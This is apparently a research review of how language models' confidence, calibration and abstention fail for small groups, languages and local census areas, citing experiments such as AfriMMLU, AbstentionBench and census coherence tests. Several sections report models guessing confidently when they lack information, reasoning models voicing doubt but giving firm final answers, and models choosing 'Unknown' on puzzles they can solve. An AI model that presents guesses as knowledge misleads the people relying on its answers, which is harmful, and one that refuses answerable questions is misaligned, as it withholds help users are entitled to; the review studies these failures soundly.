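*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to achieve this. A program finds the group with the worst calibration, adjusts the confidence there, and repeats until every group is within tolerance. In the example, it would lower confidence to 42% for the small group and raise it to 82% for the others. The model would still get 800 answers right, but an agency that shows only answers with at least 50% confidence would now withhold the 50 about the small group.

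How strict multicalibration is depends on the family of groups it covers. If the only group is "everyone", it is the same as ordinary calibration. At the other extreme, *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) points out that if every case is its own group, the confidence must equal the true probability for each case.

Some definitions of multicalibration also allow large errors in small groups. The one in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) in effect weights the error within a group by the group's share of all cases. The small group's error is then 0.05 × 0.38, or 0.019, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 0.02 despite being 38 points overconfident about that group. *Omnipredictors* (2021) describes another version that allows the condition to fail for a fixed fraction of cases. If that fraction is 5%, the exempt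 cases could include all 50 answers about the small group. A vendor's claim of multicalibration therefore means little for a small group unless the vendor also reports the error within that group.

Checking that error takes a lot of data. To measure a share of correct answers near 80% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 250 scored answers for one group at one confidence level. Covering ten evenly spaced confidence levels takes about 2,600 answers. Six ethnic categories, five languages, four age bands and disability status make 240 combinations, and checking each one separately would take more than 600,000 scored answers. Every further characteristic multiplies that number. A structural gap has no true figure to score against, so an auditor can check whether the model abstains, but not whether its number is right.

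Multicalibration also can't guarantee calibration for a group that nobody named. Suppose the 50 answers about the small group cover two communities, with 18 of 30 right for one (60%) and 3 of 20 right for the other (15%). The average is still 42%, so after the correction the model states 42% confidence for both, which is 18 points too low for the first community and 27 points too high for the second. Official categories can create the same problem. If an auditor takes the groups from survey tables that count Middle Eastern and North African people as white, the audit won't check them as a separate group.

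Researchers have tried to find the groups automatically. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) groups prompts by clustering similar ones or by asking the model yes-or-no questions about each. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) trains a program to place questions with similar confidence errors near one another, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. In a simulation with three hidden clusters and 10,000 cases, the resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

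However, that method has trouble with rare cases. A single right or wrong answer is a noisy measure of a model's confidence error, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalise neighbourhoods with too few cases. If only five test questions concern a community, the program will tend to average them with questions about other places. This is similar to shrinkage in small-area estimation, and both fail when the community is unlike its neighbours.

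### Estimating how common something is

Poor calibration within groups also distorts statistics that agencies produce with models. Suppose a model reads case notes and gives each person an 80% probability of having a job. The true rates are 82% in the large groups and 42% in the small group, which again makes up 5% of the people. The average score matches the true overall rate of 80%. In a county where the small group is half the population, the true rate is 62%, but the model still gives 80%. Multicalibrated scores of 82% and 42% would average 62% in that county.

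Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) show in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* that multicalibration is enough to give unbiased estimates under covariate shift, where the mix of people changes but people with the same characteristics keep the same chance of the outcome. In their simulation, the bias of standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to unbiased. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states and classified political texts from four countries.

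The guarantee has limits that matter for small groups. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) requires the family of groups to be rich enough to approximate how the mix has changed. In the example, knowing who belongs to the small group is enough. But if only 30% of its members in the new county have jobs, instead of 42%, the estimate will be too high, because the relationship between group membership and employment has changed. Linder and colleagues advise that calibration data cover the main characteristics on which the target populations may differ. An agency that calibrates a model on the whole state and then uses it for a tribal community may not have such data.

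### Why rare facts invite guessing

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) offers a statistical explanation for why base models give figures they never learned. Base models have been trained to predict text but have not yet been trained further to act as assistants.

The argument uses a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If one statement is removed at random from a collection, it will be missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of statements that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be new.

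If 20% of the statements about birthdays appear once, a model that predicts text well has to give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and false ones far outnumber true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7 / √n

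The singleton share is the number of facts that appear once, divided by n. Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors, and that the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

The bound can be weak. Each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) replaced this term with 2/364 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and extended the result to prompts and "I don't know" answers. They also stress that hallucination is not inevitable. A system can avoid it by looking up answers in a database and saying "I don't know" when it finds none, although such a system is not a calibrated predictor of text.

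In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by training simple word-prediction models on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The size of the effect varied between types of model, so the formula is a better guide to its direction than to a particular model's error rate.

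### From rare facts to rare groups

The claim that models must hallucinate more about small groups is an inference, and parts of it are unsound.

Kalai and Vempala give a version of their bound for separate types of facts. Suppose a million training documents include 400 facts about a small community that each appear once. The bound divides these 400 facts by the total number of documents, which gives a singleton share of 0.0004. With two types of facts, it then subtracts about 0.0065 to allow for sampling error, so the lower bound is below zero. The community would need more than 6,500 such facts for the bound to be above zero, and more than 200,000 if there were a billion documents.

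The theory depends more on how often a fact appears than on how many people it describes. Hundreds of websites may copy one press release about a small tribe, while many villages in a large country appear in only one document.

Community statistics are also less arbitrary than birthdays, because a model can estimate a community's disability rate from its age profile and the county's rate. The estimate may be close, but it will be least accurate for the communities that differ most from the usual pattern, where it will look just as plausible.

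The theory fits structural gaps least well. If nobody ever publishes a figure, it will not appear in future text either, so a good text predictor need not assign it any probability. The model produces a number because someone asks for one. Kalai and colleagues do include questions in their version, but they assume the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. They expect more errors when this assumption fails, as it probably does when residents ask about undocumented communities, but they cannot say how many more.

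The theory therefore gives good reason to expect models to guess about facts that appear once or never in the training data, but it does not give an error rate for a small group. A direct test would separately vary the size of a group and how often its facts appear. Miao and Kearns varied only how often facts appear.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain when it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

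They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model therefore gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

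The penalty only helps if the model's confidence is accurate for the group. In the 1,000-answer example with a threshold of 75%, the model assigns each answer an 80% chance of being right, which gives an expected gain of 0.2 points per answer. It therefore answers all 50 questions about the small group, gets 21 right and 29 wrong, and scores 21 − 29 × 3, or −66 points. Its total is still +200, so anyone who looks only at the total would miss the loss. Abstaining on the small group would raise the total to 266.

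### One cutoff for everyone

A confidence cutoff can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines this effect in models that classify photographs, X-rays and text.

An answer's score is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong, where zero confidence means the model is completely unsure. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for large groups and on −0.25 for a small group that accounts for 5% of the questions. A confidence cutoff of 1 removes every answer with a score between −1 and 1.

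| Group | Accuracy without a cutoff | Accuracy with the cutoff | Answer share with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Small group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All questions | 82% | 94% | 51% |

The cutoff raises overall accuracy by 12 points and lowers the small group's by 8. In the small group, most confident answers are wrong. The cutoff keeps those and removes the low-confidence answers, which are more evenly split between right and wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, raising the cutoff improves accuracy in groups that start above 50% and lowers it in groups that start below.

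The accuracy gap between groups can widen even when every group improves. In one test of sentence pairs, Jones and colleagues raised the confidence cutoff until the model answered only half of the questions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.

They also compared the cutoff with an imaginary rule that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but abstains without regard to group. The worst-performing group does at least as well under the cutoff only if the model has low confidence on that group often enough. If the group's error rate is 40% and everyone else's is 10%, its answers must be at least four times as concentrated near zero confidence as everyone else's. A model whose confidence is distributed the same way for every group cannot meet this condition.

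Jones and colleagues got better results by training models to minimise error in the worst-performing group. Accuracy became more similar across groups, and cutoffs then improved it in every group. But this training requires group labels, which are often unavailable. Their models were also classifiers rather than chatbots, although Grimbly cites work in which a single cutoff accepted requests in English more often than requests in other languages.

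Multicalibration would prevent the reversal in the table for any named group. If confidence is accurate within each group, at least 80% of the answers above an 80% cutoff will be right in every group. But some groups will get few answers. In the 1,000-answer example, a 50% cutoff would block all 50 answers about the small group, including the 21 that are right.

### When the record is plentiful but wrong

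All these methods assume that someone can tell which answers are right. Testers usually judge this by comparing answers with a published record. Suppose a model reproduces 95 of 100 published figures about a group and states 95% confidence in each answer. It is perfectly calibrated against the record. If 30 of those 95 published figures are wrong, at most 70 of the model's 100 answers are true, but it still states 95% confidence and the test still rates it as perfectly calibrated.

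A wrong figure is harder to detect when many reports copy it. It is no longer a rare fact, so the singleton argument gives no reason to expect a hallucination, and the model may give the same answer every time with high confidence. Naming the group doesn't help, because multicalibration would adjust the model's confidence to match the same faulty record.

Death certificates that record American Indian people as another race can produce this kind of error, and so can surveys that some groups are less likely to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention wrong training data only briefly, and note that later training reduces some of the resulting errors, such as common misconceptions. Later training can do this only for errors that somebody has already found.

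## Experiments on confidence and abstention across languages and groups

Theory explains how a model's confidence can be right on average and wrong about a small group, but measuring the error rate for a real group requires experiments in which the researchers know the right answers. The main experiments so far compare languages, nationalities and the largest racial categories in the United States. A separate set tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer.

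### Sixteen African languages and English

The most careful comparison is by Grimbly, who tested English against 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Yorùbá and Amharic. The main test, AfriMMLU, has 500 four-option questions in each language, professionally translated from five subjects of an English exam-style test, including elementary mathematics and geography. Grimbly ran ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and based most results on seven of them. Each model saw every question four times with the options in different positions, so that a tendency to pick the first option would not distort the results. Grimbly excluded three further models, which their developers had adapted to African languages, because they scored no better than chance even in English.

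This experiment measures how well a model serves people in a given language, rather than what it knows about a given population. Its results are relevant to a resident who asks in Yorùbá about vaccination hours, but much less relevant to one who asks in English about disability in a community of 400.

Confidence taken from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Confidence that the models stated in words had a lower AUROC, 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages. About 35% of the models' answers were right in the African languages, compared with 69% in English.

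When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched, the AUROC gap stayed the same, so lower accuracy alone does not explain it. Harder questions could explain the gap, because a high AUROC comes partly from telling easy questions from hard ones.

Suppose a model gets 48 of 50 easy questions and 20 of 50 hard ones right on an English test. It has the same high confidence on every easy question and the same low confidence on every hard one. Pairing each of its 68 right answers with each of its 32 wrong ones gives 2,176 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,440 pairs, equal confidence in 696 and lower confidence in 40. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,440 + 348) / 2,176, or 0.82. On the hard questions alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

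To see how much this matters, Grimbly ranked the English questions by how many of 5,226 other models got them wrong, then changed which ones were included in the comparison.

| English questions used | African minus English AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | −0.216 | −0.233 to −0.198 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | +0.015 | −0.039 to +0.056 |
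| The same hard questions in both languages | −0.046 | −0.101 to −0.001 |
| All of them, compared within ten bands of English difficulty | −0.191 | −0.209 to −0.172 |

Matching the languages on accuracy nearly removes the gap because it leaves only questions on which confidence is a poor guide to correctness in English too. On the hardest tenth of questions, the English AUROC is 0.54, lower than the average for African languages across all questions.

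When the languages are compared within bands of equal English difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap remains, depending on how Grimbly measured difficulty and weighted the bands. But a question that is easy in English may be hard in Igbo. Accuracy in the African languages was 46 to 56 points below English accuracy in the four easiest bands, but only one point below in the hardest. The AUROC gap followed the accuracy gap from band to band and was close to zero where the accuracies were equal. Grimbly therefore cannot determine whether the models' confidence is weaker in African languages or the questions are simply harder for them there. A developer needs to know which it is to fix the problem, although the result for the person asking is the same either way.

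### How many questions a model can safely answer

Grimbly also calculated what share of questions a model could answer in each African language while staying as reliable as it is in English. Models that answered every English question got about 31% wrong on average. If a model answers the questions it is most confident about first, and stops before its error rate exceeds the English one, it can answer an average of 7.6% of the questions in an African language (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%) and has to decline the rest. The share was highest in Swahili, at about 20%, and below 10% in most of the languages.

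Low accuracy causes about half of the shortfall. If a model gets 35 of 100 questions right, a perfect ranking would put those 35 first. The model could then include wrong answers until they made up 31% of the total, at 35 / 0.69, or about 51 answers. Grimbly calculated this ceiling for each model and got an average of 50.8%. Poor ranking accounts for the drop from 50.8% to 7.6%.

Recalibration does not change this share. Grimbly fitted a curve for each model and language to convert raw confidence into a more realistic value, and the average calibration error in the African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. But this rescaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the model reaches the English error rate at the same point. The share stayed at 7.5% on the questions Grimbly had held back for testing.

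Recalibration is still useful because an assistant with realistic confidence can decline questions it is likely to get wrong. But it would then leave most speakers of these languages without answers, and an agency that looked only at the calibration error would think the problem was solved.

Other remedies helped a little or not at all. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty. The gap was wider in larger models. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. With agreement among repeated answers as the third confidence signal, the three models Grimbly checked could answer no questions at the English error rate, even with 40 samples per question.

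The 7.6% figure is rough. It depends on a small number of very confident answers, so slight changes in their order can change it a lot. Grimbly also used the correct answers to choose each cutoff, which no deployed system can do, and the models are much weaker than today's best. Across models and languages, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly one curve, so a newer model that is more accurate in Hausa will probably have more useful confidence in Hausa too. But such a model may not be equally good in all 16 languages, since the models in *NaijaFacts* lost a lot of accuracy when asked the same questions in Yorùbá.

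### Questions about people of different nationalities

In 2024, Chen and colleagues varied the subject of the question instead of its language. They took facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base, and asked for the birth dates of 10,000 people, the founders of 10,000 businesses and the composers of 9,419 pieces of music. They tested two sizes of LLaMA, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral, all early open models. Mixtral declined to give birth dates on privacy grounds. They measured confidence by asking for a probability and, separately, by checking whether repeated answers contradicted one another. For Mistral-7B's birth dates, the calibration loss was about 100 times as large with stated probabilities as with the consistency check.

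The poor calibration described earlier for most Indian and Chinese people appeared even with the better method, which gave reasonable confidence for American and French people. India and China have the largest populations in the world, so small population cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is how often the training text mentions the individuals. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence about people and things that few Wikipedia pages link to. They plotted nationality and fame separately, so the difference between nationalities may arise partly because the Indian and Chinese people in the database are less famous.

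Their correction starts with a decision tree, which splits questions into groups through a series of yes-or-no tests on the model's internal representation of each question. The tree is built to group questions on which the model's confidence is wrong in a similar way. Each of the eight resulting groups gets its own recalibration curve.

With LLaMA-13B and birth dates, a single curve for all questions removed about 99% of the calibration loss but raised the grouping loss, the part of the error that average calibration does not show, by a third. The eight separate curves cut the grouping loss by more than 90%. Unlike the single curve that Grimbly fitted for each language, they can also change how answers rank by confidence, because 80% confidence may become 70% for one group and 30% for another. In principle, this could raise the answer share.

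The tree chose the eight groups, so none was a nationality. Calibration by nationality still improved, but Chen and colleagues show this only as curves, without an error figure for each nationality. The method is unlikely to help a very small community. Half of the data was used for fitting, about 5,000 questions on each topic, so each group had around 600 on average. A community that appeared in five of those questions would share a curve with hundreds of questions about other people, and the curve would barely reflect any errors particular to that community. The correction also did not carry over to open-ended answers. On medical questions, it gave a slightly worse Brier score than the single curve.

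### Predicting outcomes for people in the US census data

Birth dates have one right answer, so an ideal model would be certain of all of them. But even an ideal model can be uncertain when it makes predictions about individuals. Two electricians of the same age, education and working hours can have quite different incomes, so the best possible estimate of the chance that one of them earns more than $50,000 might be 60%.

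Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on records from 160,000 respondents to the 2018 American Community Survey. Their software, folktexts, turns each anonymous record into a short description. In the main test, a model reads ten facts about a respondent, such as age, occupation, education and race, and gives the probability that the person's income is above $50,000.

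Most of the models were good at ranking people by income but bad at giving probabilities. GPT-4o mini, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning an 85% chance that it gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner. A simple statistical model fitted to 1.5 million respondents had an AUROC of 0.79. But GPT-4o mini's calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.03 for the simple model.

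Those scores came from the token probabilities of two answer options. When Cruz and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to state a probability instead, its calibration error fell to 0.05 and its AUROC dropped only to 0.83. Most models trained to follow instructions improved in the same way. Grimbly found the opposite on AfriMMLU, where stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages (0.56 against 0.43) and no better in English. An agency therefore cannot assume that the better method in one setting will also be better in another.

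For each of the five outcomes in the benchmark, at least one AI model gave well-calibrated probabilities, though not always the same one. In predicting whether a young adult had moved home in the past year, no AI model ranked people as well as the simple statistical model did.

One of the tests comes close to measuring whether a model detects missing information. Cruz and colleagues gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added the other facts two at a time. When it had few facts, the model gave less extreme probabilities, as it should. But at every level of information, the version trained to follow instructions spread its scores much more widely than the base version.

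Cruz and colleagues compared white, Black and Asian respondents, the three racial categories with the most respondents. The instruction-following version of Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores 0.17 lower than Asian respondents with the same true chance of a high income. The gap was 0.13 for Yi 34B and smaller for the other models, and some models without instruction training erred in Black respondents' favour.

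There is no result for American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander respondents. The software can restrict a test to part of the population, so it would be easy to test these groups separately. A group that made up 0.5% of the test sample would include about 800 people. But the records describe only people who answered the survey. If the members of a group who answered have steadier jobs than those who did not, a model could match the survey perfectly and still overestimate the group's incomes.

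### Questions that have no answer

In all three experiments, every question had a recorded answer, so a model that declined could never be right. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, partly addresses this by mixing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer with others that do. The questions come from 20 datasets. Some are about things nobody knows, some rest on false premises, and some have had a necessary detail removed. A small language model judged whether each reply counted as abstention, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own labels for 88% of the replies they had labelled by hand.

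Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the 20 models on average, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-4o abstained on 69%. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

The type of question mattered far more. Models were close to perfect on a dataset of plainly unknowable matters, such as future events, and close to zero on medical exam questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the description of the patient. A question about the disability rate in a community of 400 is probably closer in difficulty to the medical questions. A careful reader can see that those lack a patient description, but nothing in the wording of the disability question suggests that the figure does not exist. It has the same form as a question about the disability rate in Ohio.

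Out-of-date figures raise a similar problem. Models that were more accurate on other questions tended to abstain less on questions whose answers had changed after they were trained. A model that has learned the discontinued American food insecurity figures well may therefore be more likely to present them as current.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained further in step-by-step reasoning with the models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a firm answer, so a resident who sees only the final reply would miss the doubt. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model and caused few unnecessary refusals.

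All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and the questions are in English. None of the 20 datasets is about population statistics. One involves social groups, but it tests prejudice more than knowledge. It describes ambiguous situations and checks whether a model fills in the missing details with a stereotype.

### Abstention that comes from the prompt

A high abstention rate is not always a good sign. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic puzzles, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false given a set of facts. Every puzzle had a definite answer. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

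The wording of the third option made little difference. Models chose it about as often when it was "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and one model's response described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the puzzle had no answer.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and gave the models the puzzles on which they had abstained. The models got about 66% of them right. The paper concludes that they had denied an ability they had, but this is only partly true, because some of the correct answers could have been guesses. With two options, a model that solved a share k of the puzzles and guessed at random on the rest would get k + (1 − k)/2 right, which equals 0.66 when k = 0.32. The result is therefore consistent with the models solving about a third of these puzzles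 and guessing on the others. Someone who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right would want the models to abstain on most of these puzzles.

The effect was also narrow. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions changed little, and in a family of open models the tendency faded as the models got larger. This may be why GPT-6 Sol so rarely chose "I don't know" in the medical test described earlier, even though it was one of the options.

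This is another reason to mix answerable and unanswerable questions in a test on small groups. If a model picks "not enough information" for 60% of questions about tribal communities both when the figures are public and when they are not, it has not recognised which figures are missing. The models in Ling and colleagues' experiment passed this check because they chose "Unknown" much more often for puzzles that could not be solved than for those that could.

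### How often current models guess

The best recent figures on guessing come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis (2025) built from 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed, out of those it did not answer correctly.

| Model | Guessing rate | Month in 2026 |
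|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

Developers can evidently reduce guessing a great deal. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at 92%, and the rate for GPT-6 Astra was almost 50% lower, with no loss of accuracy. The October figures are from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

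The guessing rate is easy to misread on its own. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses on half of the rest gives 20 wrong answers, the same number as a model that gets 20 right and guesses on a quarter of the rest. Yet the second model's guessing rate is half as high. A program that declined every question would score 0%, and in September the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 1%, from a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

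A low overall rate is encouraging for small populations, but it is limited evidence. If questions about small communities made up 1% of those a model missed, guessing on every one would add only one percentage point to its overall rate, so even a model with a rate of 4% could be doing this.

A model can estimate a community's disability rate from other facts, which it cannot do for the founder of a company. A model that has learned to decline questions about founders may therefore still give a disability rate. That would be acceptable if it labelled the number as an estimate, but AA-Omniscience does not test whether models do so.

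### The comparison that is missing

Each experiment covers one part of the problem.

| Experiment | Subject of the questions | What it compares | Can abstaining be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimbly | School and exam subjects | English and 16 African languages | No |
| Chen and colleagues | People, businesses and music | Nationality and fame | No |
| Cruz and colleagues | Individual survey respondents | The three largest racial categories | No |
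| Kirichenko and colleagues | General knowledge, science and medicine | Reasons for having no answer | Yes |
| Ling and colleagues | Logic puzzles and exam questions | Prompts with and without an extra option | Only in one part |

None of these experiments both compares groups and includes unanswerable questions. The group comparisons show that a model's confidence can be unreliable for one group even when it looks reliable overall, and the experiments with unanswerable questions show that models often answer when a necessary fact is missing. It is reasonable to guess that the two problems combine when someone asks about a small community, but none of the experiments tests this.

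A direct test would be to ask a model for one statistic, such as the disability rate, in many large and small places, including places with and without a published figure in each size group. If the model abstained more often where no figure exists, among places of the same size, it would be responding to the missing data. If it abstained more often for all small places, whether or not a figure exists, it would be responding only to size and would withhold published figures from their residents.

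Experiments would also need to separate a population's size from its fame. The results for India and China suggest that a village in the news every year may be easier for a model than an obscure district of a million people. The analysis would need care too, because in Grimbly's tables the same answers showed a large gap or almost none, depending on which English questions the African languages were compared with.

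## Model estimates of local populations checked against census counts

The US census publishes a population for every neighbourhood in the country, so researchers can ask a model about hundreds of small places and check every answer. They can also catch some errors without knowing the right answers, because the populations of a place's parts must add up to the population of the whole.

The Census Bureau divides counties into tracts, and tracts into block groups. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. In separate queries, they asked about each block group. These are the results for one tract in the Chicago Lawn area:

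| Area | American Community Survey | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block group 1 | 884 | 1,050 | 1,350 |
| Block group 2 | 2,065 | 1,057 | 1,254 |
| Block group 3 | 2,682 | 1,247 | 1,842 |
| Sum of the block groups | 5,631 | 3,354 | 4,446 |
| Whole tract, asked separately | 5,631 | 3,218 | 5,821 |

If ŷ is a model's answer for the tract and S is the sum of its answers for the block groups, the coherence error is:

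coherence error = |S − ŷ| / ŷ

For Grok 4.7 this is |4,446 − 5,821| / 5,821, or 24%. For GPT-6.1 Sol it is only 4%, but both of its totals are at least 40% too low, so answers that nearly add up can still be badly wrong. Grok's answer for the whole tract is within 4% of the survey figure, which shows that a model can estimate the whole well and still give bad answers for the parts.

A large coherence error proves that at least one estimate is wrong. Grok's two totals differ by 1,375 people, so at least one of them is off by 688 or more, whatever the true population is.

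### Separating inconsistency from noise

The first of two studies covered 30 tracts, six from each fifth of the income distribution, and their 89 block groups. Shah and colleagues tested nine settings, each a model at one level of reasoning effort. In the two main settings, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 at low effort answered every question three times. When the three answers were averaged, the median coherence error was 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7.

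Random variation accounts for some of this, since two answers to the same question typically differed by 12% to 14%. To measure its contribution, Shah and colleagues adjusted each model's averaged answers so that they added up exactly, put the random variation back in, and measured the coherence error again. They ran this simulation 1,000 times under each of three assumptions about the variation. Random variation alone typically produced an error of 4.8–6.4%, and no simulation reached the observed values. The other seven settings also had larger errors than random variation could explain.

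More reasoning made GPT-6.1 Sol's answers more repeatable but not more coherent or accurate. Between low and high reasoning effort, the typical difference between two answers about the same tract fell from 12.0% to 8.5%. The coherence error went from 12.0% to 13.4%, and the typical error against the survey stayed at about 15%. An assistant that judged its confidence by how closely its repeated answers agreed would have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

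The second study was ten times as large, with 300 tracts and 964 block groups, and used three GPT models. Shah and colleagues set their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules before querying the models, and scored the answers against 2020 census counts of people and housing units. The median coherence error was 16.0–28.6%. Noise alone would produce an error above 6.0–11.2%, depending on the model, only 2.5% of the time. The errors were larger than in the first study partly because the sample included tracts with one, six or seven block groups. For tracts with two to five, GPT-6.1 Sol's error was 12.1%, almost the same as in the first study.

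Sixty of the tracts contain a single block group, so the tract and the block group cover the same land and residents. The tract prompt and the block group prompt gave the same centre point and land area, and differed only in the type of area, its code and its description. When the prompt called the place a block group instead of a tract, GPT-6.1 Sol's typical answer was 17% lower, GPT-6 Luna's was 27% lower and GPT-5.4's was 29% lower.

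### Why the answers don't add up

A model that recalled the published count would have given the same answer under both labels. All three models gave Cook County's exact 2020 population every time, but they almost never matched the census for smaller areas. For both population and housing units, no model got more than 3 of its roughly 890 tract answers exactly right, or more than 14 of its nearly 2,900 block group answers. The models either never learned these numbers or could not recall them, and they estimated instead. These are not structural gaps, because the figures are public.

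When an estimator knows little about a place, its best guess is close to the typical size for that kind of place. Suppose a program knows only that a typical tract has 3,800 people and a typical block group 1,200. In a tract with two block groups, the parts add up to 2,400, which is 37% below the program's answer for the tract. In a tract with five, they add up to 6,000, which is 58% above it. The models in the second study show a milder version of the same pattern. The table gives the typical gap between the sum of the block groups and the model's own answer for the tract:

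| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

Simple regressions that estimated each area separately, from facts such as its land area and location, produced the same pattern. Shah and colleagues also cite Guo and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-5.4 tends to give neighbouring block groups similar values.

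In the first study, when one block group had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed fourfold on average and Grok's differed 2.2-fold. This narrowing, called shrinkage, is a sensible response to uncertainty, but GPT-6.1 Sol's answers should have been shrunk further. Where two of its answers differed tenfold, the real populations differed only about fourfold on average. Both results can hold because the answers also contain a lot of error unrelated to population size.

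The AI model's answer is a single number with no measure of uncertainty. The Fay–Herriot model also pulls noisy estimates towards a prediction, but it gives a standard error with the result. A resident who reads "1,247" in the AI model's answer can't tell whether it is a count or a guess based mostly on typical block groups.

Places far from the typical size are likely to suffer most. Suppose a model is right about block groups of 1,200 people, and the pull found in the first study also applies to smaller places. For a community of 400, the answers would then be:

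GPT-6.1 Sol: 1,200 × (400 / 1,200)^0.59 ≈ 630

Grok 4.7: 1,200 × (400 / 1,200)^0.35 ≈ 820

If a clinic had recorded 20 cases of a disease there, the true rate would be 5%, but the rate calculated from Grok's population estimate would be 2.4%.

### What happens when a model may not refuse

The prompt told the models to give their best estimates "even if you are uncertain; do not refuse". The studies therefore can't show how often the models would have abstained without this instruction, or whether they would have offered a range or a warning. Nor is an answer evidence that the model failed to detect that it lacked the information.

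The first study also asked for median household income, which the Census Bureau does not publish for nine of the 89 block groups. For one of these, block group 1 in the Chicago Lawn tract, GPT-6.1 Sol gave $41,250 and Grok 4.7 gave $42,800. Repeating the questions without the ban on refusals would show whether models abstain more often when the Bureau has published no figure, which is close to the comparison missing from earlier experiments on abstention. Nine areas are too few to measure this well, but Cook County has 4,002 block groups, and about 400 of them would lack an income figure if the proportion is the same as in the sample.

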